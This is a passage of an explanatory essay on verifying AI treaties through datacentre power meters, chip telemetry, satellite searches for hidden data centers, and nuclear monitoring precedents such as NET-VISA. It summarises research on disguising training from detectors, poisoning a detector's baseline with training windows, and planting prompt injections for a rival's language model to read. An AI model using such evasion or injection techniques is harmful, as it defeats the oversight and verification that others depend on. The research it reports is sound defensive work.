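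Inspectors might not have access to individual chips and would then have to rely on a power meter for the whole building. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then exchange their results, about once a second, so the building's power use has a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a program that follows this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down, using only two meter readings a second. In five-minute recordings, the program detected at least 96% of undisguised training with a false-positive rate of 1%.

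They then assumed that the operator knew exactly how the detector worked, and tested eight disguises. Only one was much use to a cheater. In its strongest form it hid training in 73% of the five-minute recordings, but over a full day the detector still caught 87% of those runs. In small experiments, the disguise's various forms also needed 93 to 267% more computing to train a model equally well. These are impressive results for such a crude detector, but they come from simulated data, because companies don't publish detailed power measurements of their data centers. The simulation of inference is especially uncertain, since Kimpson and colleagues had to design it themselves and haven't checked it against real measurements.

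A power meter is much worse at showing how much computing took place, which inspectors need to know to enforce a limit on FLOP. In their other paper, Kimpson and colleagues measured how the energy cost of an operation varies on Nvidia's A100 chips and calculated how much undeclared computing a meter could fail to rule out. In the worst case, this was 116% of the most computing the chip could have done in its declared mode. The figure fell to 5.9% if the inspectors could also re-run the declared work and the prover accepted several other restrictions. At a large data center, even 5.9% would be far more than MIRI's ceiling allows.

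### What an alarm is worth

In Rahman and Tajdari's experiments, 62% of the runs were training, so most alarms were bound to be correct. Under a treaty, hidden training would probably be much rarer. Suppose inspectors test 1,000 sites once each and 5 of them are cheating. With a detection rate of 98.9% and a false-alarm rate of 3.06%, the forest would flag about 5 cheaters and 30 honest sites, so only about 14% of its alarms would be correct.

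One remedy is to test the flagged sites again and act only on a second alarm. If the two tests were independent, an honest site would have a 3.06% of 3.06% chance of failing both, or slightly less than one in a thousand. That would leave about one false alarm among the 995 honest sites. The forest would still catch nearly all 5 cheaters, so about 84% of alarms would be correct.

The remedy works less well when cheaters disguise their training well. With a detection rate of 43%, only about one of the 5 cheaters would fail both tests, and the other four would go undetected. Half of the remaining alarms would still be false.

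Errors at the same site are also unlikely to be independent. A site usually does similar work from one day to the next, so work that resembles training in the first test will probably resemble it again in the second test. Kimpson and colleagues list several innocent causes of a training-like rhythm, including servers that only read users' prompts, large batches of automated evaluations, and the circuits that regulate a chip's power.

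Kimpson's single-chip study shows how persistent such an error can be. It applied two forests published by Gargiulo and Kulp to new recordings from the same type of chip. The first forest, which had learned from examples of disguised training, detected all three disguised runs of a particular kind. But it also classified every window of prompt reading, a normal part of inference, as training, so an honest site that spent its days reading prompts would fail each time it was tested. The second forest, which hadn't learned from disguised examples, wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the prompt reading but completely missed one of the disguised runs.

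Even a modest overlap between the two tests' false alarms makes the second test much less useful. Suppose that 10 of the 30 false alarms come from sites whose lawful work always looks like training, and the other 20 happen by chance. A second test clears almost all of the 20 but none of the 10, so the remaining alarms would be right about a third of the time, instead of 84%. A second test helps more if it uses a different kind of evidence, such as an outside sensor or a re-run of the declared work, because the same lawful job is less likely to cause a false alarm on both.

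Testing each site once is a simplification. Rahman and Tajdari's 3.06% false alarm rate applies to a 30-second window, and a chip under constant observation would produce 2,880 windows a day, including about 88 false alarms. Inspectors would need a rule for combining the results. For building-wide meters, Kimpson and colleagues add up the evidence from successive five-minute windows and raise an alarm only when the total passes a limit. This produced three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without forbidden training. The rule assumes that errors in different windows are independent, but they warn that a real data center might have background loads that last for weeks.

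Kimpson suggests treating an alarm the way nuclear inspectors treat an anomaly, as a reason to ask questions and not as a finding of guilt. That seems right for all of these classifiers. But someone has to be available to answer the questions, and the prover has to accept being questioned fairly often because of false alarms.

### What both sides would have to trust

A random forest is a long list of numerical tests that two governments can both examine, even if they distrust each other. They could train it separately from the same examples and the same random starting number, feed in the same readings, and check that the answers match. The forest has no aims that could conflict with theirs, and, unlike a language model given the same telemetry, it can't be misled by instructions hidden in the data. Rahman and Tajdari have published the code for their workloads and invited others to try to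 defeat the classifier.

The training data needs much more scrutiny. Gargiulo and Kulp's two forests used the same method and differed only in their training examples, yet only one flagged an ordinary chatbot server as breaking the rules. Neither forest gave any sign of which mistakes it would make. A prover would want the data to include many examples of lawful work, a verifier would want many examples of disguised training, and both would have to check that every label was correct.

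Kimpson's approach doesn't need a shared collection of cheating examples, but it relies on recordings from the prover's own chip. Kimpson tested what happens if those recordings are faulty. If inspectors forget to record one kind of declared work, the program raises alarms almost constantly whenever the chip does that work, so somebody notices. If some training gets into the recordings, the program can stop detecting training without any outward sign. In one test, the recordings that set the alarm level contained 340 windows of honest work. Adding 18 windows of training reduced detection of one disguised run from 100% to zero, and the number of false alarms also fell.

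Inspectors can look for this kind of blind spot by running known training on the chip and checking that the program flags it. But the test has to resemble what a cheater would do. In the case of the 18 windows, the program still flagged more than 99% of ordinary, undisguised training, so a simple test would have missed the problem. The recordings should also cover several days, because a program that learned from a single session wrongly flagged 29% of the same declared work on other days.

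Kimpson's main recommendation is that inspectors witness the recordings and make sure the prover can't train during them. For those few days, the inspectors would need another way to know what the chip was doing, such as reading the code that runs on it.

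## Searching satellite images and intelligence for undeclared data centers

Chip sensors and power meters are useful only at data centers that inspectors already know about. A state would have to find the others mostly with its own satellites, sensors and intelligence, used without the other side's cooperation. These are called national technical means. The United States and the Soviet Union used them to check compliance with nuclear treaties from the 1970s, and a recent plan to use AI more in such monitoring also concerns nuclear weapons.

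### Nuclear inspections from orbit

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It allowed 18 on-site inspections a year, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the Kremlin offered to keep to the treaty's numerical limits for one more year, without verification, and President Trump apparently didn't reply before the deadline.

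*Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) proposes a successor to New START that needs no visits. Igor Morić is a physicist at Princeton, and Matt Korda tracks nuclear arsenals for the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank. Under their plan, both countries would keep New START's limits, resume exchanging data about their weapons and promise not to interfere with each other's satellites. The countries would also put their weapons on view, which the paper calls "cooperative technical means".

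The inspecting side would choose a missile silo and a time window, and the host would open the silo door while a satellite passed overhead. Submarines in port would open their hatches. Bombers and mobile launchers would carry painted codes large enough to read from space. The host would also uncover the front of a chosen missile so the inspecting side could count its re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere. Satellites can't show whether a cone holds a warhead or a decoy, so the count would give only an upper limit on the number of warheads.

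AI would do a fairly modest share of the work. Radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud, would image air bases, and an algorithm would find the aircraft, sort them by type and count the nuclear bombers. When the sky cleared, the system would point a higher-resolution optical satellite at the same base. Human analysts would then read the codes on the aircraft and compare them with the other side's declarations.

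Other algorithms would compare successive radar images of warhead storage sites to reveal vehicle tracks that an ordinary photograph doesn't show. Morić and Korda suggest covering the access roads with compacted sand, or laying metal chains across them, so that a passing truck leaves a clearer trace. The algorithms would alert analysts to unusual activity, and the analysts would have to work out its cause.

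Finding objects in military images is an established use of AI. According to SCSP's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), the Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 because drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. Morić and Korda illustrate their proposal with radar images of Dyagilevo, a Russian air base, in which an algorithm detects and classifies airplanes and helicopters. This example shows that the method can work, but one base is too few to estimate how often it would miscount.

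Satellite images also have limited resolution. The sharpest widely sold ones have pixels about 30 centimeters across. American B-52 bombers that can carry nuclear weapons have a fin about that long that distinguishes them from those that can't, so the fin would be only about one pixel long in an image. Morić and Korda don't know whether commercial images could reliably show if an open silo contains a missile. They think military satellite images probably could, although the host country might put an inflatable decoy inside.

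They accept that a state could hide a few weapons, but they argue that cheating on a scale large enough to matter would require many separate deceptions over several years, each of which would risk discovery. As evidence, they cite an American government assessment from January 2025, nearly two years after Russia's suspension. In it, the government expressed high confidence that Russia had not undertaken large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. The assessment presumably also drew on secret intelligence, so it is weaker evidence for a system that relies on commercial satellites.

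### Errors that start with the training images

Someone has to choose and label the images such an algorithm learns from. Sara Al-Sayed, an engineer, studies how bias in those images might affect the interpretation of data about strategic weapons, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' profile *Sara Al-Sayed*. Such bias could cause trouble between rivals even if the algorithm were accurate on average. If each side trained its own version on its own images, the two governments might honestly report different numbers of bombers at the same airfield.

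Al-Sayed also researches arms control that rests on trust and promotes it, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Dr. Sara Al-Sayed*. Automated monitoring could undermine that trust. A program that flags every departure from routine will flag road repairs and fire drills, and a government that receives hundreds of such alerts may start to see its rival's ordinary behavior as suspicious.

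Morić and Korda's plan partly protects against this. A joint commission would discuss puzzling observations, and the parties would look for inconsistencies over a long period instead of treating one image as proof. Morić and Korda also consider a refusal to explain something a better sign of cheating than what inspectors see, since even on-site inspections rarely uncover direct violations. But the commission could examine only a limited number of cases, so the algorithm's false-positive rate would still matter.

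### What gives a data center away

Wasil, Reed and colleagues applied the same idea to AI in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). They proposed that states search satellite images for undeclared data centers and use machine learning to classify what they find. They thought infrared images were especially promising because chips give off a lot of heat. They also suggested a promise of non-interference like the one in the nuclear treaties. They did not build or test a detector.

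From above, a large data center looks much like a warehouse, with a broad, flat and often pale roof, but the equipment around it is more distinctive. The research group Epoch AI explains in its *Methodology* that it recognizes AI data centers by a combination of three features: cooling units with visible fans, beside the building or on its roof; a row of backup generators, usually diesel, along its walls; and a substation that connects the site to the electricity grid.

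Substations in the United States are usually open lots full of electrical equipment, but in China they are often inside buildings. A detector trained mainly on American sites might therefore learn to look for visible equipment, which many Chinese sites don't have. This is an example of the bias that Al-Sayed studies.

Construction is easier to follow in satellite images than operation, because the outside of a data center changes much less once the roof is on. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of a 100-megawatt site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with its builder's announcements. On April 21, 2025, the company reported that the steel structures were complete, but a satellite image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Images taken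 during construction may also reveal where the rows of computers will stand.

Overhead photographs have also exposed a broken rule. At xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, the permits covered 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs taken from an airplane in spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines. This case is encouraging for treaty verification, but the location of Colossus was public, and local people had a reason to check.

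Heat might reveal whether a finished building is in use. HotSat-2, a commercial thermal satellite launched in March 2026, produces images with a resolution of up to 3.5 meters, which is sharp enough to show useful detail on buildings, according to the Federation of American Scientists study. However, the study leaves thermal imaging to future research and describes automated detection of data centers as "primarily conceptual" for now. A detector would need a large collection of training images and a reliable way to tell data centers from other industrial buildings, such as factories, which can also be hot.

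### From cooling fans to chips

People can already estimate a known data center's size from its cooling equipment. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and estimates how much heat each can remove, based on its type and the number and size of its fans. It then adds up these estimates and allows for heat from other equipment to estimate the power available to the computers. Dividing that by the power each chip needs, including its share of the power used by the server and network, gives an estimate of the number of chips.

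The method is quite accurate for one that relies on photographs. At one Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers and estimated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit. Where it had another reference value, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, its model gave between 77% and 118% of that value. Epoch AI tuned the model on these references, though, so errors at new sites could be larger. In a further analysis, it estimated that 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

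Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI at first mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, and calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a building that was plainly too small to use that much power.

The method also works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a site in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of power for computing and the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips. The estimate combines satellite images with company disclosures and information about Huawei's chips, so it doesn't test whether the method can find a site that someone wants to hide. It would also be too imprecise for a treaty with a strict limit. If it were off by up to a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the total could be anywhere from 58,000 to 113,000 H100-equivalents, and about 290 H100s are enough to break MIRI's limit.

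Epoch AI's records have grown quickly. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reported on 13 large American sites with about 15% of all the AI computing capacity delivered worldwide. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its records covered 46% of the capacity in use, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, mostly in the United States, and leaves out many that it could probably find, so its coverage isn't a detection rate. But it calculates that coverage much as a treaty body might, by comparing the capacity it has located with the capacity that chip makers have sold. The capacity it hasn't located, somewhere between 21% and 70% of the world's total, includes many lawful data centers that nobody has recorded. A treaty body would need a register of those before it could use the unlocated capacity to look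 for hidden data centers.

### Adding documents and intercepts

Epoch AI rarely finds a data center just by looking through satellite images. It usually starts from a news story, a company announcement or an existing database. For example, it learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from *The New York Times*. Its researchers then searched images of Madison County, found a large area of cleared land, and recognized buildings that matched an Amazon site in Indiana. When such a search fails, they use AI tools to search text sources, and often find an address in a permit. An air pollution permit can also list the backup generators and their capacity.

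A government could do this on a much larger scale and add secret sources. Wasil and colleagues proposed monitoring electricity use, customs records and financial transactions for signs of hidden data centers. A language model could read such records in many languages and work out which ones refer to the same place. It might connect one company's large power contract, a second company's shipment of servers and a third company's advertisement for cooling engineers, all at neighboring addresses. Intercepted messages might then show who owned the three companies.

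Combining clues is valuable because searching a whole country produces many false alarms. Suppose a country has 50,000 large industrial buildings, and 10 of them contain hidden data centers. An image classifier that detects 90% of hidden data centers and wrongly flags 1% of other buildings would flag 9 of the 10, along with about 500 other buildings. If all 9 had surprisingly large power contracts, but only one in 50 of the other flagged buildings did, checking the contracts would cut the 500 to about 10. Roughly half of the remaining flagged buildings would then contain hidden data centers.

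This calculation assumes that hidden sites have power contracts that analysts can find. A government that wanted to conceal a data center could keep the permits offline, build the site inside a power station, and buy the equipment through shell companies or use domestic chips that never pass through customs. Wasil and colleagues list most of these tricks. The government could also publish false records that lead analysts to a real warehouse, or plant a prompt injection in documents it expects a rival's language model to read. Records held outside the country, such as a foreign chip maker's sales, are harder for the government to alter and so probably more useful.

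The Nuclear Threat Initiative and C4ADS, two American nonprofits, have used machine learning to search large trade datasets for illicit nuclear trade, and governments later sanctioned some of the entities the two groups found. This suggests the method can produce real leads, but it doesn't show how many smugglers the method missed. Epoch AI already searches documents for data centers on a small scale, with people doing some of the searching and checking. A system that combines images, contracts, customs records and intercepts to find hidden sites is still a proposal in Wasil and colleagues' paper.

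Such a system would reveal much more than violations. Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative* that even narrow compliance data can become revealing when a rival combines it with satellite images and records of power use, hiring and supply chains. The rival might infer a company's schedule for developing models, or how quickly a country could mobilize its computing capacity. It could also store the data and analyze it again years later with better AI. The prover might then supply less data, which would leave the verifier less certain and lead it to demand more access. Better analysis could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

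Daley's warning applies most clearly to data the prover has to hand over. A state can't stop foreign satellites from photographing its roofs, and its rivals will analyze those images with or without a treaty.

### Small sites and ordinary buildings

Size is the main limit on searching from above. The Federation of American Scientists study concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may occupy existing commercial or industrial buildings and lack the usual signs. According to the study, even large sites may look too generic for analysts to find without already knowing the location. The study is considerably more pessimistic than Koopmanschap and Barten, who give a figure of 10 megawatts.

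For a treaty like MIRI's, neither threshold is low enough. A 50-megawatt site could hold about 36,000 H100s, which would reach the draft's training ceiling in about 19 hours. A 10-megawatt site would take four days. A cluster of 290 H100s would draw about as much power as 300 American homes. Nearly all of that power would become heat, but a thermal image would probably show only one warm building among many.

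Larger clusters can also be hard to spot. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as developers pack more power into each building. A state could also build underground and pump the heat into a lake or the sea. Satellites would still make a very large secret project more difficult, because such measures would add cost and delay.

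Hidden warheads should be easier to spot in satellite images than hidden chips. Morić and Korda expect a hidden stockpile of any military value to need bunkers, several layers of fencing and sheltered loading areas, all of which show up in photographs, whereas chips need only power, cooling and a network connection.

States could still help analysts by registering the location of each large data center, announcing new construction, and agreeing not to cover cooling equipment or enclose substations. Analysts could then exclude registered sites from their search, and a state would need to explain any unregistered building with rows of chillers. These measures would do little to expose a small cluster in an office basement.

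### Evidence that a government can't show

In August 2019, President Trump posted on Twitter a secret satellite photograph of a failed Iranian missile launch. Independent analysts used the shadows and the camera angle to identify the satellite, USA 224. The picture also showed that American spy satellites could resolve details of 10 centimeters or less, about three times finer than most high-resolution commercial images. The disclosure gave anyone hiding equipment from those satellites a better idea of what would be visible.

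A government with secret evidence of an undeclared data center would face the same difficulty. Publishing the evidence might expose the satellite, intercepted channel or employee that provided it, but if the government kept the evidence secret, other governments would have to take its word.

Morić and Korda's solution is to use commercial images, which a government can publish without revealing anything about its own satellites. Open-source researchers have already shown how persuasive these images can be. In *Eyes in the Sky*, Korda (2026) recalls that they discovered 320 new missile silos in China in 2021. Morić and Korda think the American government probably knew about many of the silos already, but the researchers' images made them public. An intelligence agency could also use a secret tip to decide where to point a commercial satellite, then publish only the new picture.

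Commercial satellite images would be less convincing evidence of undeclared data centers than of missile silos. A field of silos in a desert has few innocent explanations, but a warehouse with an unusual number of cooling units might be a food store or a lawful data center that its owner forgot to register. Intelligence agencies would be most reluctant to reveal the evidence that could settle the matter, such as an intercepted order for chips.

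Using AI to combine the evidence would make a finding harder for other governments to check. If a model concluded from 40 secret records that a building contained chips, they couldn't repeat the analysis without seeing the records. Publishing an image detector would let a prover test camouflage against the detector before building anything. The finding would therefore be most useful as a reason to request an inspection, where inspectors could collect evidence they were free to show. Under MIRI's draft, however, the United States or China could veto an inspection.

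Even if a search finds nothing, governments would have to decide how large a secret cluster they could tolerate missing. Daley argues that this is a political judgment, which technical evidence can inform but not settle. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists had not come up with either number. Daley expects opponents of an AI agreement to cite every imaginable way of cheating as proof that nobody could verify it.

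## Machine screening in the nuclear test ban and nuclear safeguards

The United States and the Soviet Union argued over inspections in 1963 because seismologists couldn't always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. Inspecting the site might settle the question, but it would also give the inspectors a chance to spy. The talks failed, as Daley recounts, and the treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

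A treaty banning all nuclear explosions opened for signature in 1996 but still isn't in force, because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it haven't. Its organization in Vienna, the CTBTO, already runs a worldwide monitoring network, and software does the first sorting of the data. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has begun to use machine learning on its camera footage. These screening systems are probably the closest working precedents for an AI verifier.

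### From tremors to a list of events

According to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the finished network will have 321 stations, of which 293 were certified by the end of 2025. Some record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans or very low-pitched sound in the air. Others collect radioactive particles and gases.

Software first processes the recordings from each station separately. When a signal becomes much stronger than its recent average, the software records a detection and measures its arrival time, strength and direction. It must then identify which detections at different stations came from the same event. This is difficult because many events happen every day, waves from one earthquake reach a station by several paths, and many detections are only noise.

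According to the CTBTO's *International Data Centre*, member states receive automatic, unchecked lists of events one, four and six hours after an event. Analysts then review the results and issue a corrected bulletin within two days. Miljanovic Tamarit, Arora and colleagues (2023) point out in *Current Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* that the automatic lists are the first products that would show a suspicious explosion.

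### How NET-VISA builds its list

From 2001, a program called Global Association matched the detections. It divides the Earth's surface into cells and tries the combinations of detections that could have come from each cell. It then resolves the overlaps using many settings that are hard to tune.

Nimar Arora, Stuart Russell and colleagues developed NET-VISA, a program that uses a probabilistic model of how events produce detections. The model includes how often earthquakes occur in each place, how long waves take to reach each station, how likely a station is to detect an event of a given size, and how often it records noise. The program searches for the set of events that best explains the detections.

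It begins by treating each detection as the first wave from a possible event. It reassigns detections between events, then tries 100 random changes to each event's location, depth, time and magnitude and keeps the best. After repeating these steps, it discards any event that explains its detections no better than noise would.

Suppose six stations each record a signal that is ten times more likely if an event occurred than if there was only noise. If the signals are independent, together they multiply the odds of a real event by a million. If a nearby station should have detected the event but didn't, the odds fall.

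The model assigns a higher probability to events in places with a history of earthquakes, which could be a problem if a state tested a bomb where earthquakes are rare. The developers therefore gave every location on Earth a nonzero probability of an event. North Korea's 2013 test had a total score of 821.5, and its location lowered that score by only 12.7 points. Even the most favorable location in that year's data lowered an event's score by 4.4 points. Location would matter more for a small explosion that only a few stations detected, because its total score would be much lower.

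NET-VISA learns much of its model from bulletins that analysts have already corrected. For years it updated itself every week from the previous 60 days of data. CTBTO staff chose 60 days after comparing several periods, weighting a missed event ten times as heavily as a false alarm. Setting that ratio meant deciding how many false alarms a missed event was worth, a small version of the 1963 question. *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA*, by Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues, describes the newest version, which instead learns from a much larger body of past data.

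### Sixteen years of testing

The project grew out of a 2009 workshop on what machine learning could do for the CTBTO. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) reports that NET-VISA missed 60% fewer events than Global Association.

The CTBTO introduced NET-VISA cautiously. In one early trial, analysts returned to three days of data they had already reviewed and used a button that displayed NET-VISA's additional events. Of the 116 events displayed, the analysts accepted 42 as real, and six of those met the standard for the official bulletin. In July 2017 the CTBTO began running NET-VISA alongside the older program, and from January 2018 all analysts used the button in their daily work. The table compares the two programs with the official bulletin between July 2018 and July 2019.

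| | Global Association | NET-VISA |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the bulletin's events that the program found | 69.8% | 86.4% |
| Share of the program's events that were not in the bulletin | 55.9% | 52.5% |

The share of missed events fell from about 30% to 14%, which is close to the 60% reduction. But more than half of each program's events never reached the bulletin. Some were false, and others were real but too weak to qualify, since the bulletin includes only events that at least three of the main stations recorded.

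The bulletin is an imperfect standard for comparison because analysts started from Global Association's list, which probably favored the older program, and because an event that everyone missed wouldn't count against either program. The CTBTO therefore also used a set of events from 2013 that other seismologists had located to within 5 kilometers. NET-VISA found more of these than Global Association or the CTBTO's own analysts. It was slightly worse at events more than 300 kilometers deep, but those are too deep to be nuclear tests.

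In 2025, a working group of the member states approved NET-VISA's list as the analysts' new starting point. By then there was strong evidence that NET-VISA was better than Global Association at finding earthquakes. There is little evidence on whether it is better at finding nuclear tests, because the only known tests since 1998 are North Korea's six, and Global Association detected all of them. Violations are so rare that nearly all the events the software finds have innocent causes, and the same is true of alarms from chip telemetry.

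### What analysts change

The analysts work from the recordings themselves. They correct arrival times, add signals that the software missed and delete events that it assembled from unrelated noise. Sometimes the software has merged two events or split one into two, and the analysts reassign the signals to the right events. They also look for events that the software missed altogether.

Over the 1,200 days from January 2018, Global Association listed about 196,000 events and NET-VISA about 223,000. The analysts' list, which included events too weak for the official bulletin, had about 160,000, or 134 a day. That list grew by 4.6% after they started using NET-VISA.

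Human review also limits how sensitive the system can be. The number of events rises exponentially as their magnitude falls, so the CTBTO doesn't try to cover weaker ones. Better software could probably list many more, but the analysts wouldn't have time to check them all.

### Who decides whether it was a bomb

The CTBTO doesn't accuse any state of testing, even in its reviewed bulletin. Seismic and sound waves can suggest that an event was an explosion, but they can't show that it was nuclear. To find out whether it was, the CTBTO looks for radioactive material, which may take days or weeks to drift to a station. It gives every member state full access to the raw data and the analysis, and leaves the "final judgement" to them. Many states have their own data centers, so a government that distrusts the CTBTO's result can repeat the analysis.

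A recent dispute shows how this works when the evidence is weak. In February 2026 an American official, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of secret nuclear testing, including an explosion on June 22, 2020. He said China had hidden its testing by decoupling, which means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity to weaken the seismic signal (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). China called the accusation groundless.

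The CTBTO (2026) confirmed that its network had recorded two very small events that day, 12 seconds apart. The network can identify explosions equal to about 500 tons of TNT or more. These events were far below that level, so the CTBTO couldn't determine their cause from its data. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a signal that looked somewhat like an explosion but could also have come from an earthquake, so it could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

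Decoupling in rock might reduce the apparent size of an explosion by a factor of 20 to 40, according to an American scientific review that Liang cites. A 400-ton test would look like one of 10 to 20 tons. Better signal matching might help locate such an event, but someone would probably still have to visit the site. The treaty allows on-site inspections only once it is in force, and neither China nor the United States has ratified it.

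### Camera footage from nuclear plants

The IAEA has a great deal of evidence to review. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 inspections and other checks in the field, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Inspectors go through the camera footage for signs that an operator has moved nuclear material without declaring it. Thomas, Passerini and colleagues note in *Deep Learning Techniques To Increase Productivity Of Safeguards Surveillance Review* (2021) that this takes considerable effort, especially at complex sites with many cameras.

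The usual review software detects motion, so it also flags a worker walking past. Researchers have trained neural networks to recognize particular objects instead. One system recognizes the casks that carry spent fuel from cooling ponds to dry storage at CANDU reactors, a Canadian design. In tests, it was far more accurate than motion detection. It analyzes images on the IAEA's servers and passes the results to the software that inspectors already use.

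The IAEA reports that AI already helps its staff analyze information and review footage, and that it is exploring other uses. Euratom, which inspects nuclear material within the European Union, is introducing a tool that removes 98% of the events its inspectors once had to review by hand. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, developed the tool and reports in *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) that it still finds everything that matters.

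If the tool reduces 1,000 events to 20, inspectors can easily check the 20. Any violation it missed is among the other 980. People can test for such errors by reviewing a random sample of discarded events. If they looked at 3,000 and found nothing important, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than one discarded event in 1,000 mattered. But this wouldn't rule out an operator who had learned what the tool ignores and planned to use that knowledge only once.

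Participants at an IAEA technical meeting on AI recommended penalizing missed events when developing such tools, and noted that there are ways to show what an algorithm is responding to. They expected AI to become a "smart aid" to inspectors but not to replace them, and didn't think it was good enough to make decisions on its own.

### Whether AI should give the verdict

In September 2025, President Trump proposed an AI system to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that AI should support people in this work but should never determine whether a state has complied. One reason is that governments are unlikely to accept a judgment they can't examine. Another is that 74 of the 113 states that submitted annual reports under the convention kept them restricted,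 so a system trained on public reports would mostly scrutinize the states that made theirs public. States could also feed the system false information.

Under this proposal, an alarm would only prompt discussion with the state, which would receive the reasons for the alarm and have time to reply in writing. Formal consultations would follow if questions remained.

This is sensible, but it may be hard to keep AI in a supporting role. When there is too much evidence for people to read, the software effectively decides what is innocent, as it already does for 98% of the events at Euratom. People can still stop a false accusation, but they won't see a violation that the software has cleared.

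Reviewers may also come to defer to a program that is usually right. The CTBTO's experience is fairly reassuring, since its analysts rejected almost two-thirds of the extra events in the three-day trial. But they had the recordings to check, and the program was often wrong. To review an inspector agent's verdict in the same way, a person would need access to at least some of the records, and the agent was supposed to make that access unnecessary.

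### Why AI agreements are harder

Most of the signals NET-VISA sorts come from earthquakes and other natural events, which no one is trying to disguise. Even a state that hides a test can't stop the waves from reaching stations in other countries. The operator of a data center, by contrast, can change the workload, the software and sometimes the readings themselves. Nuclear safeguards are a closer comparison, because the operator of a nuclear plant might want to fool the cameras. But casks of spent fuel are heavy and look much the same from year to year, whereas an operator can change how a training run looks with a few lines of code.

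Late detection is also less useful for AI training than for nuclear tests. Detecting a nuclear test an hour afterward is useful because the test itself is the violation and other states can still respond. A state that has finished a forbidden training run already has a model it can copy and use. Daley points out that detecting the run at that stage provides information but no warning.

Daley considers a fairly modest agreement, under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, and draws three warnings from the history of arms control. One is that openness conflicts with secrecy. Recordings of earthquakes reveal little, so the CTBTO can share them with all 187 signatories. Checking an AI cluster could reveal more because, like a fermenter that might produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, it has many possible uses. Another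 is that better monitoring can mean better spying.

The last warning comes from the 1963 dispute, which showed that how much doubt to accept is a political choice. The argument over decoupling followed the same pattern. Decoupling could hide a nuclear test, but its effect depended on the rock, the cavity and how well the tester contained the explosion. Opponents of a test ban assumed conditions that favored the cheater, while supporters stressed how hard decoupling was and what would happen to a state that was caught.

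Daley thinks these problems make each other worse. When a state discloses less because it fears spying, opponents of the agreement in the other country use the remaining doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear. To slow this cycle, Daley wants the inspected party to be able to confirm what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed. Experts whom both sides trust would also test possible ways of cheating, without publishing instructions.

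Some of that testing could begin before there is a treaty. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the test ban's monitoring system. The CTBTO then took another 16 years to move from a workshop to approving NET-VISA. Earthquakes behaved much the same throughout, but AI chips and training methods change too quickly for such a slow process. Daley proposes short rounds of testing that states could start separately or unofficially. States could run a new program beside the old one, as the CTBTO does, but they would also need people to keep inventing new ways to cheat, because ordinary data-center records won't contain enough examples of cheating.

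## Warhead inspection and the Chinese AI verifier

If two states agreed to dismantle some of their nuclear warheads, each would want proof that the other wasn't handing over fakes and keeping the real weapons. An inspector would have to confirm that a sealed container held a real warhead without learning its design, which measurements of the warhead could reveal. According to *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018), concern about such leaks had prevented the practical use of these checks for more than fifty years.

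American and Russian treaties mostly avoided the problem by limiting missiles and bombers instead of warheads. Inspectors took some radiation measurements, but only to answer simple questions. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, for example, they had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside but carried a different arrangement of warheads (*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, 2026). Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* that no state has yet tried to confirm warhead dismantlement under an agreement with another state.

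Researchers have spent more than thirty years preparing for such an agreement. Most of their designs are information barriers, which show the inspector only whether an object passes or fails. Some check for agreed attributes, such as plutonium of a certain grade. Others compare the object with a template, a stored measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as real. The inspector might choose that warhead at random from a deployed missile, since a state is unlikely to keep fakes on its missiles.

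### TRIS and its 17 numbers

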